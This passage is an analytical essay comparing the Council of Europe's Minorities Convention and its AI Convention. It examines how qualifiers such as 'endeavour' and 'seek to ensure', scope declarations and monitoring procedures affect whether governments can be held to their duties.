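# Does the Record of Europe's Minorities Convention Predict Weak Enforcement of the Council of Europe's AI Convention?

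## The two treaties and the question

The Council of Europe's framework conventions on national minorities and on artificial intelligence both set out general duties and leave governments to choose how to carry them out. The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (the Minorities Convention) opened for signature in 1995 and entered into force in 1998. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), which deals with how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024 and had not entered into force by late October 2026.

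A common criticism of treaties of this type is that governments ratify them quickly because the duties are vague, then use the same vagueness to avoid acting. The Minorities Convention has operated for more than 28 years, long enough to check this criticism against what governments did. It is harder to judge what that record implies for a treaty on AI.

### The Council of Europe and how it makes treaties

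The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg that exists to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It was founded in 1949 and now has 46 member countries, all European. It is not part of the European Union, and it is separate from the similarly named European Council, the EU body that sets the Union's general political direction. The Council of Europe's *Member States* lists all 27 EU states as members.

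The EU can pass laws, such as its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that bind member states without each state's separate consent. The Council of Europe has no such power, so its member governments negotiate conventions that bind only the states that ratify them. The organisation's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, is unusually strong because the European Court of Human Rights gives judgments that bind the states concerned. Neither of the two framework conventions has a court of its own.

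The Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020) describes the stages a treaty goes through. A committee of experts drafts the text. The Committee of Ministers, the member governments' decision-making body, sends the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion and then adopts it. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. The Committee of Ministers also decides when and where the treaty opens for signature.

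When a treaty also requires ratification, a government that signs it shows only that it is willing to continue the process. Bradley (2011) calls this a "simple signature" in *Treaty Signature*. The signatory must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

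A signatory consents to take on a treaty's duties by ratifying it. Its government deposits a document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and the treaty enters into force once enough signatories have done the same, usually after a waiting period. For example, if the last necessary ratification arrives in January, the treaty enters into force on 1 May. From then on, the states that have ratified it are its parties. A statutory text in the same guide commits member states to put the question of ratification to their national authorities within a year, or within eighteen months in exceptional circumstances, but does not commit them to ratify.

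The Council of Europe publishes an explanatory report with most of its conventions, including both framework conventions. The report is a commentary by the experts who drafted the text. It can help governments apply the treaty, but the Council's *About Treaties* states that such reports are not an authoritative interpretation. They are still good evidence of what the drafters intended.

### The Minorities Convention

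According to the *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities and Explanatory Report* (1995), the Council of Europe took up minority rights in its first year. In 1961 the Parliamentary Assembly proposed an article on minorities for a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, but in 1973 a committee of experts concluded that there was no special legal need for one. After the Cold War, at a summit in Vienna in October 1993, heads of state and government instructed the Committee of Ministers to draft a framework convention "with minimum delay". They also ordered work on a separate protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, covering individual rights in the cultural field. The committee drafting the framework convention started in late January 1994, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 10 November 1994.

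The treaty opened for signature on 1 February 1995, needed twelve member states to ratify it, and entered into force on 1 February 1998. Any member state may join, and the Committee of Ministers may invite others. It is now in force in 38 states, according to the Council of Europe's *About the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*. Russia has withdrawn.

Parties to the minorities convention promise members of national minorities equality before the law and protection from assimilation against their will. They also accept duties concerning language, schooling, the media and participation in public life. The treaty does not define "national minority" because the member states could not agree on a definition. Each government therefore decides, in good faith, which groups the treaty covers. Some use a set list of traditional groups, while others apply the articles to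 a broad range of people. The Committee of Ministers monitors implementation with the help of an Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts.

### The AI Convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 1, the treaty aims to make activities across the lifecycle of AI systems, from design to decommissioning, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

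The AI convention took much longer to prepare than the minorities convention. One committee began examining in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible, and a successor drafted and negotiated the text from 2022. The Council of Europe lists as participants its 46 member states, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, six other non-member states, including Australia and Uruguay, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

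Council of Europe member states, the non-members that helped write the AI convention, and the EU may sign it. Other countries can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania had become the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026. The signatories are fifteen member states, the EU, and five other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

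The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and in late October the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no other ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. Because the treaty is not yet in force, it has, strictly speaking, no parties, and so the Conference of the Parties, the body of government representatives that is to follow up the treaty, has no members.

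### Two meanings of "framework"

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general aims and principles and leaves the detail to be set elsewhere. The two treaties differ on where that detail is set.

The Minorities Convention leaves national law and policy to fill in its general duties. Minority situations varied so much from country to country that the drafters settled on what their explanatory report calls "programme-type provisions", which set objectives that each state undertakes to pursue, with some discretion about the means. They did not intend these provisions to apply directly, so the provisions normally take effect through national law or policy. The Council of Europe still explains the word "Framework" as meaning that states have room to fit the provisions to their own situation. Under Article 18, states should try to conclude agreements with one another, especially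 with neighbours, where the protection of a minority calls for them. But the treaty does not provide for later Council of Europe instruments to fill in the general duties.

The preamble of the AI Convention uses "framework" in the other sense. It refers to the treaty's "framework character" and adds that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues. This pattern is familiar from environmental law, where the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical targets to the United Nations climate convention of 1992. The terms of reference of the committee that negotiated the AI Convention also allowed for a binding text of general principles, accompanied by additional binding or non-binding instruments.

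But the AI Convention is also a framework in the same sense as the Minorities Convention. Article 6 requires each party to implement the treaty's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system", which again leaves the means to governments. No tighter instruments followed the Minorities Convention, apart from whatever neighbouring states agree between themselves, so its record largely shows how states treat general wording when it is left to stand alone. Tighter instruments may follow the AI Convention, although the preamble uses the word "may" and does not promise any. If they do arrive, a forecast based on the older treaty would hold only for the years before them.

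### Compliance, effectiveness and enforcement

The argument about vague treaties tends to conflate three ideas. Compliance is the match between what a state does and what the treaty requires. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the treaty causes. Enforcement is any means of making a state comply, from a court order to public criticism.

Article 10(2) of the Minorities Convention, on using a minority language with officials, contains many qualifiers, or wording that loosens a duty. The duty arises only in areas where members of a minority live "traditionally or in substantial numbers", only if they request it, and only if the request "corresponds to a real need". Even then, the state must merely "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" the conditions for using the language with administrative authorities. The drafters chose this loose wording deliberately; the Council of Europe's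 explanatory report cites the financial, administrative and technical difficulties of working in several languages and describes the provision as "worded very flexibly".

In a hypothetical town, a fifth of the residents speak a minority language, but every clerk and form uses the majority one. The minority speakers ask for bilingual service. The ministry studies the request, finds that it has neither the money nor the staff, and concludes that it can do nothing more for now. Although the residents still have no bilingual service, the ministry has a respectable case that it endeavoured to provide it and so complied in full. A strict reader might dispute that.

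A treaty can also have more effect where a state breaches it than where the state complies. Suppose pressure under the treaty leads the ministry to open bilingual offices in three towns, when it could have afforded them in ten. The ministry is arguably in breach over the other seven, yet the treaty has done more than it did in the town where the ministry complied. And a country that ran bilingual offices long before 1995 complies fully, though the treaty caused none of it.

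A resident who thinks the ministry gave up too soon cannot ask the European Court of Human Rights to rule on Article 10(2), because the drafters gave the court no power to interpret the Minorities Convention. She can hope for enforcement only in the broad sense of the word. The Advisory Committee may hear of the case on a country visit and criticise the government in a published opinion, and the Committee of Ministers may then take up the point in a resolution.

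The AI Convention has similarly worded provisions. Under Article 15(2), each party "shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human being. A government could reasonably argue that it had complied even if no chatbot in the country had changed.

### The claim in three links

The charge against framework conventions is really a chain of three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

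1. Speed: vague duties lead states to ratify sooner.
2. Compliance: vague duties lead to weaker compliance afterwards.
3. Transfer: what held for minorities will hold for AI.

The main evidence on speed is the dates of signature and ratification. Three years from opening to entry into force can be judged fast or slow only by comparison with other treaties, preferably ones from the same organisation with tighter duties. Other explanations for quick ratification also need to be ruled out. Sixteen of today's member states joined the Council of Europe between 1990 and 1996, according to its accession dates, and a government that has just joined a human rights organisation may have reasons to ratify its treaties that are unrelated to how loosely they are worded. The AI Convention offers a further test, since its duties are also general and governments have had more than two years to ratify it.

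The vaguer a duty is, the harder it is to breach, as the town hall example shows. This complicates the compliance link, because loose wording should improve a state's compliance on paper, and a clean record would prove very little. A fair test has to check whether states fall short even of the loose duty, and whether the treaty plausibly caused any change. Monitoring records, which include state reports, expert opinions and resolutions, give their strongest evidence on shortfalls. Country case studies can trace whether a government acted on a single recommendation, and why. Statistical studies cover many states at once, but their main difficulty is selection, because the states that ratify a treaty may be the ones that already behaved as it requires.

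The Minorities Convention also allows a comparison between loose and firm wording. The duty on town halls is loosely worded, whereas Article 10(3) requires states to guarantee that members of a minority learn promptly, in a language they understand, why the police have arrested them. If vagueness weakens compliance, states should comply better with the duty on arrests than with the one on town halls. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the European Convention on Human Rights already contains much the same guarantee on arrest, and a court enforces it. States may accept firm wording mainly where it requires little change.

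Evidence on whether the Minorities Convention's record carries over to the AI Convention comes from comparing the two treaties' texts and follow-up bodies, from framework treaties in other fields, and from the AI Convention's first steps. The two treaties clearly differ in whose behaviour has to change. The Minorities Convention deals largely with what public authorities themselves do, such as running schools, staffing offices and putting up street signs. The AI Convention also applies to AI in private companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating it within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors.

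The treaties also differ in who monitors them. The Minorities Convention has an Advisory Committee of independent experts, while the AI Convention's follow-up body consists of government representatives. If the experts account for much of what the Minorities Convention has achieved, predictions based on its record could be too optimistic for the AI Convention. They could also be too pessimistic, because Article 26 of the AI Convention requires every party to have an independent domestic mechanism to oversee compliance, and the Minorities Convention has no equivalent requirement.

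## What the two texts oblige states to do

Loose wording matters most where a treaty requires a government to provide or organise something, because those duties take money and effort. The main duties of this kind in the Minorities Convention concern the use of a minority language with officials (Article 10(2)), bilingual place names (Article 11(3)), minority-language teaching (Article 14(2)) and participation in public life (Article 15). The AI Convention requires governments to act on human rights (Article 4), democracy (Article 5), transparency and oversight (Article 8), reliability (Article 12), remedies (Article 14), procedural safeguards (Article 15), risk management (Article 16) and public consultation (Article 19).

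### Firm duties, qualified duties and invitations

A simple rule sorts these clauses by how tightly they bind. Each numbered paragraph counts as one provision, as does an article without numbered paragraphs, and the wording of its main clause decides its class:

- A firm duty requires the state to do or ensure something, without a qualifier.
- A qualified duty asks only for an effort ("endeavour", "seek to"), lets the state judge whether or how far to act ("as appropriate"), or caps the duty at what resources or existing obligations allow ("as far as possible", "to the extent").
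- An invitation merely encourages the state to act, or calls on it to do so.

Adjectives such as "adequate" do not count as qualifiers, because they describe the result, not how hard the state must try. The table applies this rule to the Minorities Convention and the AI Convention (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Provision | What the state has to do | Qualifier in the main clause | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
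| Minorities 10(2) | Make it possible to use a minority language with officials | "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" | Qualified |
| Minorities 11(3) | Show place and street names in the minority language too | "endeavour" | Qualified |
| Minorities 14(2) | Offer teaching of, or in, the minority language | "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" | Qualified |
| Minorities 15 | Create the conditions for effective participation in public life | None | Firm |
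| AI 4 | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations | None | Firm |
| AI 5(1) | Stop the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions | "seek to ensure" | Qualified |
| AI 5(2) | Protect democratic processes and public debate | "seek to protect" | Qualified |
| AI 8 | Have transparency and oversight requirements in place | None | Firm |
| AI 12 | Promote the reliability of AI systems | "as appropriate" | Qualified |
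| AI 14(1) | Ensure remedies for human rights violations | "to the extent" other obligations require them | Qualified |
| AI 14(2) | Ensure records, information and a way to complain | None | Firm |
| AI 15(1) | Ensure safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights | None | Firm |
| AI 15(2) | Have people told that they are dealing with an AI system | "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context" | Qualified |
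| AI 16(1) | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | None | Firm |
| AI 16(2) | Match risk measures to the context and the severity of the risk | "as appropriate" | Qualified |
| AI 16(3) | Deal with adverse impacts | "seek to ensure" | Qualified |
| AI 16(4) | Assess the need to ban certain uses | "where it considers" them incompatible with human rights | Qualified |
| AI 19 | Have important AI questions discussed in public | "seek to ensure", "as appropriate" | Qualified |

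Of the four provisions from the Minorities Convention, one is a firm duty and three are qualified duties. Of the fourteen from the AI Convention, five are firm duties and nine are qualified. None of the eighteen is an invitation, but the AI Convention has some elsewhere, such as Article 13, which calls on each party to set up controlled environments for testing AI.

Two of the duties classed as firm could arguably be classed as qualified. Article 15(1) of the AI Convention applies only where a system "significantly impacts" human rights, and under the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), each party decides which systems do. Article 14(2) has a firm main clause, but two of the three items listed under it contain the word "appropriate". Reclassifying both as qualified would leave three firm duties out of fourteen.

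The proportions also make the two treaties look looser than they are as a whole. The Minorities Convention uses "endeavour" in only four paragraphs, three of which are in the table. Many of its other duties are firm, such as the duty to recognise every minority member's right to learn the minority language. The AI Convention requires states to "seek to" protect or ensure something in five paragraphs. All five are in the table, but the firm duties on accountability and data protection are not.

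A firm duty may still require very little. Article 15 of the Minorities Convention contains no qualifier, but it does not say which conditions a state must create. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists measures that states "could promote", including consulting minorities on new laws, involving them in regional development plans and decentralising government. A state that consults minorities but does not decentralise can reasonably say it has complied.

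The firm duties in the AI Convention also leave states discretion in another way. Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report says that the treaty does not aim to create new ones. Most of the duties also ask a state to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose this wording so that laws that predate the treaty could be enough, and they also accepted administrative measures and non-binding guidance. A government could therefore try to meet Article 16(1), the firm duty on risk management, by publishing guidelines for its ministries. Whether that was enough would depend on how serious the risks were, which the government would assess itself.

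### Language teaching and notice of an AI system

Two of the qualified duties show how much a state can leave out. Article 14(2) of the Minorities Convention deals with minority-language teaching, and a government can rely on any of its conditions:

- The pupils must live in an area that the minority inhabits "traditionally or in substantial numbers". The treaty gives no figure.
- There must be "sufficient demand". The drafters deliberately left this undefined as well.
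- The state must "endeavour to ensure" the teaching, so it owes an effort and not a result.
- It must do so "as far as possible". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this makes the teaching depend on the resources available.
- It acts within the framework of its own education system and chooses the means.
- It must provide "adequate opportunities" either to learn the language as a subject or to study other subjects in it. It does not have to provide both.
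- Under Article 14(3), none of this may interfere with learning the official language.

Suppose the parents of sixty children in a border district ask for a primary school that teaches in their language. The ministry could offer two hours of language lessons a week instead, and it would probably comply with the minorities convention. It could also cut those lessons in a bad budget year if it could show that the money had run out. In a neighbouring district where only four families ask, it could decide that demand is insufficient and offer nothing.

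But the ministry could not ignore the parents' request, because a government that never considers a request has not endeavoured to meet it. It also could not stop the parents from teaching the language themselves. The explanatory report says of the right to learn a minority language that "there can be no exceptions to this". Article 13 adds a right to set up private schools, although the state does not have to pay for them.

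Article 15(2) of the AI Convention is much shorter. It requires states to "seek to ensure" that people are notified when they are interacting with an AI system. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives some guidance on when notice is "appropriate for the context". A chatbot on a government website would probably require a notice. A system would not require one if the notice would defeat its purpose, as in some police work, or if it is obviously a machine.

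The duty to give notice under Article 15(2) covers only direct interaction. If an AI system sorts a woman's benefit claim in the background, she gets no notice under that article, though Article 14(2) may entitle her to some information. The text also does not say when the notice must appear or what form it must take, so a government might argue that a line in the terms of use is enough. A state that has chosen not to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies could leave out a bank's chatbot, but it could hardly defend doing nothing about the chatbots of its own tax office.

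Summaries of the treaty tend to overstate this duty. *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the European law journal eucrim, states that procedural safeguards "must include" notice to people interacting with AI systems. The treaty requires only that states seek to ensure such notice.

The teaching clause has more conditions, but it is not clearly weaker, because outsiders can check several of them, such as how many speakers live in a district and how many parents have asked for lessons. Nobody can check the AI convention's "as appropriate for the context" in the same way. The teaching clause's wording is also easier to justify. Teachers and textbooks are expensive, and the drafters gave the same practical reasons as for Article 10(2). Telling someone that they are talking to a chatbot costs almost nothing. The exceptions for police work and obvious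 cases are sensible, but the AI convention's drafters could have attached them to a firm duty.

### How states can narrow the scope

A duty also matters only for the people and activities that it covers. Because the Minorities Convention leaves each government to decide which groups are national minorities, many of them filed declarations, which are formal statements of how a state understands a treaty. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (2023), a collection of official texts, reprints the declarations as they stood in December 2022. At that time 39 states had ratified, and 14 of them had told the Council of Europe whom the treaty covered in their country:

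- Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Slovenia and Sweden named particular groups. Denmark named only the German minority in South Jutland, and the Netherlands only the Frisians.
- Austria, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Switzerland gave a general definition. All five definitions require citizenship, though Latvia extends the treaty's rights to some permanent residents without citizenship, unless a law makes an exception.
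- Liechtenstein, Malta and Spain said that they had no national minorities. Spain nevertheless applies the treaty to its Roma citizens.

The other 25 states filed nothing on the subject, but they may still limit who is covered through their own laws.

These declarations can matter more than any qualifier. Germany's names the Danes, the Sorbs, the Frisians, and the Sinti and Roma. It leaves out German citizens of Turkish descent, so the question of whether there is "sufficient demand" for Turkish lessons does not arise, however many parents want them. Liechtenstein and Malta described their ratifications as acts of solidarity and said they had no minorities to protect under the treaty. The Advisory Committee interprets the treaty's scope for itself, but it cannot cancel a declaration.

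Russia objected to this practice when it ratified the treaty in 1998. It said that no state was entitled to write its own definition into a declaration, and that excluding permanent residents who had been arbitrarily deprived of citizenship went against the treaty's purpose. Russia named no country, although Estonia had limited its definition to citizens the year before.

States can also make reservations, which exclude or change a duty for the state that makes them. The Minorities Convention has no article on reservations, so the general rules of international law apply. Malta made a reservation to Article 15, the only firm duty among the four in the table, so far as it would give minorities a right to vote or stand for election. This fits the idea that firm wording makes governments cautious, but governments also protected themselves against the loosely worded duties. Latvia declared that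 it would apply Articles 10(2) and 11(3) without prejudice to its constitution and its laws on the state language, and Switzerland made a similar declaration about the language used in dealings with officials. These declarations suggest that the wording "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" did not remove all of the governments' concerns.

The AI Convention lets governments narrow which activities they regulate, but it has no comparable gap about whom it protects. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the treaty to AI used by public authorities or by private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.

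Each party must say how it will do this in a private-sector declaration, which it files when it signs or ratifies. It can either apply the duties in Chapters II to VI, which include everything in the table, to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures need not involve new legislation and may be voluntary. A company that screens job applicants with AI could face binding rules in one country and a voluntary code in another, and both governments could say that they had complied. Governments have made different choices in the declarations filed so far.

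Article 3 also excludes three kinds of activity:

- A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out. They must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
- Matters of national defence are outside the treaty entirely. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's own Statute.
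- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The drafters tried to limit the national security exclusion. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers the civilian use of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But the treaty does not define national security, so a government could try to exclude a surveillance system by calling it a security matter.

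Article 33 lets a federal state limit its commitment where its constitution gives powers to its regions. The treaty still binds the central government, which must recommend the provisions to the regional authorities and encourage them to act. Article 34 allows no other reservation. This is stricter than the Minorities Convention in one respect, because no government can join the AI Convention and declare that it has no AI to regulate. But Article 3 already gives governments much of what they might want from a reservation. A state that would have reserved the right not to regulate private companies can choose "other appropriate measures" instead.

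### How the Minorities Convention got its wording

If governments chose loose wording so that more states would join, the drafting records should show that they rejected firmer texts because some states would not accept them. Firmer proposals did exist for the Minorities Convention. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists several that the experts considered before the Vienna summit of October 1993. Austria had proposed a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, the Parliamentary Assembly had drafted another, and the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had proposed a separate convention on minorities.

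The two protocols would have changed the most, because the European Court of Human Rights rules on protocols to the European Convention on Human Rights as well as on the convention itself. Parents who could not get teaching in their language might have been able to take their government to court, which they cannot do under the Minorities Convention.

In September 1993 the Council of Europe's steering committee for human rights reported that there was no consensus on what "national minorities" meant. A month later the Vienna summit ordered the framework convention and a protocol limited to cultural rights, but the protocol never followed. The Committee of Ministers, not the experts, drafted the convention's provisions on monitoring and some provisions "requiring political arbitration". The Parliamentary Assembly criticised the outcome in 1995.

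The drafting record best supports the argument that weaker terms were needed to get states to join in the case of the missing definition of "national minority", which the drafters acknowledged leaving out because states could not agree on one. The evidence is weaker for the duties themselves. The drafters cited varied national situations and the cost of using several languages. Those may have been the real reasons, or a polite way of saying that some governments would not sign anything firmer. The explanatory report does not say which governments opposed a protocol or whether any threatened to stay out.

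### How the AI Convention got its wording

The AI Convention's drafting is easier to trace because several drafts are public. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the intergovernmental body that negotiated it, began with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), a proposal by the committee's chair dated 30 June 2022. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) followed in January 2023. After governments had gone through it once, the chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 7 July. The Council of Europe (2023) published the results of the second reading on 18 December, and the committee finished the text in March 2024.

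Four subjects became looser along the way:

| Subject | June 2022 | July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The treaty applies to public and private actors alike | The scope article mentions neither | Each party chooses between the treaty's duties and "other appropriate measures" |
| Notice of an AI system | Everyone has a right to know | Everyone has a right to know, unless it is obvious | States "seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" |
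| Banned uses | Bans on social scoring and on some biometric systems | States set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Each party assesses whether it needs a ban |
| National security | A ground for restricting certain rights | A ground for restricting the treaty's principles | Parties need not apply the treaty |

The zero draft would have banned public authorities from using AI with biometric data to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring that decides who gets access to essential services and leads to unfair treatment. By January 2023 the draft no longer contained the article on prohibited practices, but it still included the right to know and the equal treatment of private companies.

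The right to know lasted longer and was still in the July 2023 draft, with an exception for obvious cases. That draft also kept the option of dealing with a human where appropriate. So the right to know became a duty to "seek to ensure" notice at some point in the last eight months of negotiation. The duties on democracy changed in the same period. The July 2023 draft required states to take "the necessary measures to ensure" that nobody used AI to undermine democratic institutions, while the final text requires measures that "seek to ensure" this.

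The zero draft was one official's opening proposal, and governments had not agreed to any of it. Many provisions in the July 2023 draft were also the chair's own suggestions, which the committee had not yet discussed. Differences between these drafts and the final treaty therefore do not always show governments retreating. Negotiators usually start from an ambitious text and soften it. Some changes also strengthened the text. Article 24 of the final treaty requires parties to report to one another on what they have done, which the zero draft did not.

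The sharpest public dispute was over how the treaty would apply to private companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by an advocacy group that observed the negotiations, cites a January 2024 news report that the EU was preparing to resist an exemption for the private sector. In March the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, raised concerns about the treaty's scope and its lack of clear prohibitions. In April the Parliamentary Assembly complained that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports that the Assembly asked member states to fix this by applying the treaty in full to private companies when they ratified it.

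In September 2023, civil society groups also asked governments to leave the term "national security" out of the treaty, or to allow it only as a reason for restricting particular rights by law, where necessary and proportionate. The second option was close to the zero draft. Governments instead chose a general exclusion, with a reminder that international law still applies. By then the groups had less influence on the text than they wanted, because the committee had decided in January 2023 to keep them out of its drafting group.

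The treaty's rules on private companies are a compromise. The EU and the Assembly did not get equal treatment of the public and private sectors, but every party must address the risks from private-sector AI and declare how it will do so. The official explanation, which CAIDP reproduces, is that legal systems around the world differ. The drafts do not attribute proposals to governments, so they do not show who insisted on giving parties this choice or who would have refused to sign without it.

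There is more direct evidence that wide participation was a goal. In June 2022 the member governments' representatives told the committee to focus on general common principles and to keep the treaty open to non-member states. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the federal clause is meant to let as many states as possible join. The zero draft had allowed no reservations, so the drafters clearly gave up some strictness on this point to gain members. The same motive probably explains the private-sector choice, but this is not proven. The explanatory report gives examples of sensible exceptions to the weaker duty to tell people about AI systems, but it does not explain why the drafters replaced a right with a duty to make an effort.

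If governments accepted looser duties to attract countries from outside Europe, they have only partly succeeded so far. Five such countries have signed the AI convention, but none has ratified it.

### The case for loose wording and the case against it

The best argument for loose wording in the Minorities Convention is that national conditions differ. Sweden's declaration lists Sami, Swedish Finns, Tornedalers, Roma and Jews, while Denmark's names one minority in one border region. A rule that every school must offer minority-language classes when ten parents ask might be easy for one country and impossible for another with few trained teachers. Negotiators would probably have had to set any single rule low enough for the least prepared state. A general duty at least lets outsiders ask more of a rich country than of a poor one.

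The main argument for keeping the AI convention's principles general is that the technology changes quickly. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters wanted states to be able to apply the principles flexibly in "rapidly changing contexts". The drafting history supports this reasoning. The committee's texts defined an AI system in four different ways in less than two years, and the final version uses a definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, revised in November 2023. A treaty that had fixed detailed technical requirements in 2022 might have been out of date before anyone signed it.

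But these arguments justify general wording better than they justify weak duties. A right to know that one is dealing with an AI system is firm, and it applies however the system works, so new technology is no reason to replace it with a duty to "seek to ensure" notice. Differences between countries are a good reason to let each government choose how to teach a minority language. They are a weaker reason to leave "sufficient demand" undefined, because parents then cannot know how many of them have to ask.

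Loose duties make it hard to show that a government has done too little, because one that has the money but not the will to do more can use the same words as one that cannot afford to. This uncertainty harms the people the treaty is meant to help.

The drafters could have accommodated national differences without leaving so much undefined. The Minorities Convention could have required each state to publish its own threshold for "sufficient demand". Large and small countries could then have chosen different numbers, and parents could have held each state to its choice. The AI Convention similarly requires each party to declare which route it will take for private companies. But a party may amend its declaration at any time, and Article 3 does not prevent it from switching to the weaker route.

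## How each treaty checks on its parties

When a treaty requires a government only to "endeavour" or to act "as appropriate", someone has to judge whether the government has done enough. Under the Minorities Convention, independent experts judge first and the Committee of Ministers makes the final judgement. The AI Convention has no international committee of experts. Its parties will report to one another, and each must also have an independent oversight body at home.

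### A monitoring cycle under the Minorities Convention

Articles 24 to 26 of the Minorities Convention contain only an outline of this process. The working procedure is in rules that the Committee of Ministers adopted in 1997 and revised most thoroughly in 2019. Under the Council of Europe's current rules, a monitoring cycle has six steps:

1. The government reports on its laws and other measures. The first report is due within a year of the treaty's entry into force for that state, and later ones every five years. The Council of Europe publishes each report when it arrives.
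2. The Advisory Committee collects evidence. It can question the government and seek information from international organisations, ombudsmen and civil society groups. It can also decide to visit the country.
3. The committee approves a draft opinion and sends it to the government, which has at least two months to correct factual errors or point out what needs clarifying. Both sides must keep the draft and the government's reply confidential.
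4. The committee considers the reply, adopts its final opinion and sends it to the government, which may comment again.
5. The Council of Europe publishes the opinion when those comments arrive, and after four months at the latest. A government that gives written reasons can ask for a delay of up to two more months. Its comments also become public.
6. The Committee of Ministers adopts a resolution on whether the government's measures are adequate. It may add recommendations and set a deadline for the government to report back on them.

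If the treaty enters into force for a country on 1 May 2030, the country's first report is due by 1 May 2031 and its second by 1 May 2036. Each later deadline falls five years after the previous deadline, so the third report is due in May 2041 even if the second arrives eighteen months late.

A government cannot necessarily stop the monitoring cycle by withholding its report. Once a report is more than twelve months late, the Advisory Committee can ask the Committee of Ministers for permission to begin without it. The ministers decide without a debate unless a delegation requests one. Before 2019 the Advisory Committee had to wait 24 months, according to the Council of Europe's *Revised monitoring arrangements of the Framework Convention*. The Council of Europe's *Other decisions of the Committee of Ministers* lists earlier such requests concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cyprus, the United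 Kingdom, Bulgaria and the Netherlands.

The 2019 revision also introduced the confidential exchange over the draft. In the Council of Europe's *14th activity report* (2024), Petra Roter, then the Advisory Committee's president, called it an essential part of the process. The exchange lets a government correct a wrong figure before publication, which should leave less to argue about afterwards. But minority groups cannot see what the committee changed between the draft and the final opinion, or why.

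The committee can also act between cycles. If two-thirds of its members agree that a situation is urgent, it can ask any party for information and publish its findings. It needs the government's agreement to make an urgent visit, though the rules require it only to inform the government of an ordinary one. Russia and Azerbaijan reserved their positions on the urgent procedure when the Committee of Ministers adopted it, and Russia added that it did not consider itself bound by it.

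The expert committee is independent in how it reaches its opinions, but it relies on governments for its members and its powers. Each party can nominate at least two candidates, and the Committee of Ministers elects one of them to a list. It then appoints between 12 and 18 people from that list for four-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. It also approves the experts' rules of procedure. The experts sit as individuals, must be independent and impartial, and cannot vote on the opinion about the country that nominated them.

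### What the experts and ministers cannot do

Neither the Advisory Committee nor the Committee of Ministers can fine a government, order it to change a law, or rule on an individual's complaint.

The resident who wants bilingual service at her town hall can hope at most for a resolution criticizing her government, which has a seat on the committee that adopts it. The Council of Europe says these resolutions are largely based on the experts' opinions, but the rules do not require the ministers to follow those opinions.

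The experts also have little control over what happens after a resolution. They help monitor the follow-up only when the Committee of Ministers instructs them to. A government may invite them to a follow-up event, and their own rules say they should try to attend. If it does not, they may have to wait until the next cycle to ask in detail what the government did.

### How the AI Convention's procedure would work

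Article 24 of the AI Convention requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The report must explain how the party applies the treaty to public authorities and their contractors, and how it deals with risks from other private companies. The Conference decides the format and process. The treaty does not set the later intervals, require publication, or name anyone to assess the reports.

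Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because the text of the Minorities Convention has them too. It requires later reports only "on a periodical basis" and does not require anyone to publish the reports or the experts' opinions. The later rules set the five-year interval and the publication deadlines.

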